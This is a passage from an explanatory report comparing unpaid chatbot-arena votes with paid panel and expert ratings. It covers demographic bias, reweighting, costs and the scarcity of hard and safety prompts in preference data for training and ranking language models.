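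Unrepresentative samples cause the same problem. Petrova and colleagues found that age divided their participants more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. A site with mostly young visitors would rank it higher than the general public would, no matter how many visitors voted.

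A site's operator can correct this bias if it knows who is voting. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer model A, and 90% of the site's voters are young. A's recorded share is 58%. If younger people make up half of the population, weighting each group by its real size gives 50%. Petrova and colleagues use census figures to make this kind of adjustment. Arena can't do the same because it doesn't know its voters' ages. Weighting also works badly when a group has few voters.

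### Panels that copy the arena format

Like Arena, HUMAINE and Showdown hide the models' identities from voters and compute Bradley–Terry scores, and both companies present their panels as more representative than a site anyone can visit. Only Prolific pays for the votes. Scale's contributors vote in its Playground app, which gives them free access to leading models. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that participation is "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors see the access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Showdown is therefore a second unpaid channel that offers free model access in return for votes, although it draws on people Scale has already recruited for other work.

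| | Arena, text | Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Free access to models | Free access to models | £9 an hour |
| Who can vote | Anyone | Verified Scale contributors, one account each | People from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK |
| Judgment | One vote | One vote | Five questions after at least three exchanges |
| Share concerning software | About a third of votes | 12.4% of prompts (coding) | 2.4% of conversations (technical help) |
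| Votes or comparisons | 9.2 million | Not stated in the launch materials | About 24,000 |

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. By that measure, the subjects in both panels are closer to ordinary use than those in Arena. However, the categories are not identical, and ChatGPT is only one product.

Showdown occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare the current model with another. Users can decline before they see either answer, so the answers can't affect whether they take part. The margins of error in the first ranking, mostly between five and nine points, suggest a total on the order of 100,000 votes. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, contrasts Scale's contributors with the hobbyists on other sites. Scale's contributors are still not typical of the public, since their median age is 31, nearly 89% have a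 college education and only 7% are 55 or older.

Prolific's participants choose their own topic and send each message to two models at once. GPT-4o mini monitors what they write, warns those who make little effort, and removes them after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed. The typical session took about 15 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the models tested, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best.

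Gemini ranks first in HUMAINE, as it did in Showdown before the correction for style. HUMAINE's formula adjusts for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics but not for the length of answers, so part of Gemini's lead may come from the same preference for long replies. Paying raters and balancing the panel don't remove a preference that nearly everyone shares. Gemini also does better with older people in both panels. In Scale's data, it tied with ChatGPT and Claude among users over 50 but not among younger ones.

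Neither Prolific nor Scale gave the same pairs of answers to both its own panel and Arena's visitors, so differences between the rankings could come from the raters, the prompts, the list of models or the statistics. Both companies also gain if developers come to distrust Arena, since Prolific sells access to paid participants and Scale sells annotation. Petrova and colleagues published their data, so others can check their ranking. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, which makes it harder to game but prevents them from verifying it.

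Studies in which paid and unpaid raters judge the same answers give better evidence about the two groups. The BlenderBot team ran such a check with crowdworkers, and Chiang and colleagues ran one with experts. Neither check covers the strongest current models.

### What the contract buys

Developers pay vendors mainly for judgments that users can't give or give too rarely, and expert judgments are the clearest case. Ai2, the nonprofit that hosts WildChat, ran SciArena, where researchers compared answers to scientific questions. By mid-July 2026, 1,693 users had cast 3,919 votes and explained 985 of them. Arena collects that many text votes in a few hours.

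The researchers ranked OpenAI's o3 first, ahead of the newer GPT-5, because they found its answers more detailed and more to the point. On Showdown, o3 came ninth and a version of GPT-5 led. The two rankings cover different model versions and dates, but a developer who wants to serve scientists would probably learn more from the 3,919 votes than from far more votes by the general public.

At Mercor's rates, a 15-minute judgment by an expert costs a developer $15 to $50. HUMAINE's participants earned about £2.25 for 15 minutes, so the whole dataset cost around £54,000 in wages, excluding Prolific's fees and the cost of running the models. The table applies these prices to larger datasets.

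| Number of 15-minute comparisons | At HUMAINE's wage | At Mercor's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 (HUMAINE) | £54,000 | $360,000 to $1.2 million |
| 1.4 million (Llama 2) | £3.2 million | $21 million to $70 million |
| 9.2 million (Arena's text ranking) | £21 million | $138 million to $460 million |

These estimates are high for ordinary chat because simple comparisons take much less than 15 minutes. They still explain why developers who want millions of judgments turn to users and reserve experts for questions that users can't judge.

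Hard prompts are scarce in unpaid data because people mostly ask for ordinary things. Scale rated the difficulty of Showdown's prompts from 1 to 5, and most scored 3 or lower. Reasoning tasks made up 4% of the prompts. Versions of Claude that think at length before answering beat the standard versions on difficult prompts, but those prompts were too rare to improve their overall rank. A developer that relied on such votes might wrongly conclude that the extra thinking had no benefit. A developer that pays contractors can order as many difficult prompts as its budget allows.

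Safety cases are even scarcer, and payment alone doesn't help. When Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. The participants had chosen their own topics, and a conversation about football or recipes rarely shows how a model handles a dangerous request. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to bring out these differences. A few hundred such cases may be enough, judging by the effect of WildReward's 572 corrected labels.

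Contracted work also lets a developer slip in questions with known answers and stop using the raters who fail them.

### The mix that developers use

No developer of a leading chatbot appears to have published the proportions of paid and unpaid data in its training. The BlenderBot team's figures for a research system work out to about four user ratings for every paid label, although classifiers rather than people labelled most of the final training data.

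In a September 2025 post on Cursor Tab, Jain claims that most language model providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and calls Cursor's constant training on user actions unusual. Jain is describing other companies from the outside, and Cursor has a reason to present its method as new.

Spending is a rougher basis for comparison. Asplund estimates annualized revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, $1.5 billion for Scale and $1.1 billion for Handshake, another supplier of expert labour, against $100 million for Arena, the largest seller of unpaid votes. The three vendors' combined revenue is about 46 times Arena's, but some of it pays for work unrelated to preferences, and Handshake's figure is gross. The comparison also leaves out the ratings developers collect from their own users, which cost almost nothing and appear in no vendor's accounts.
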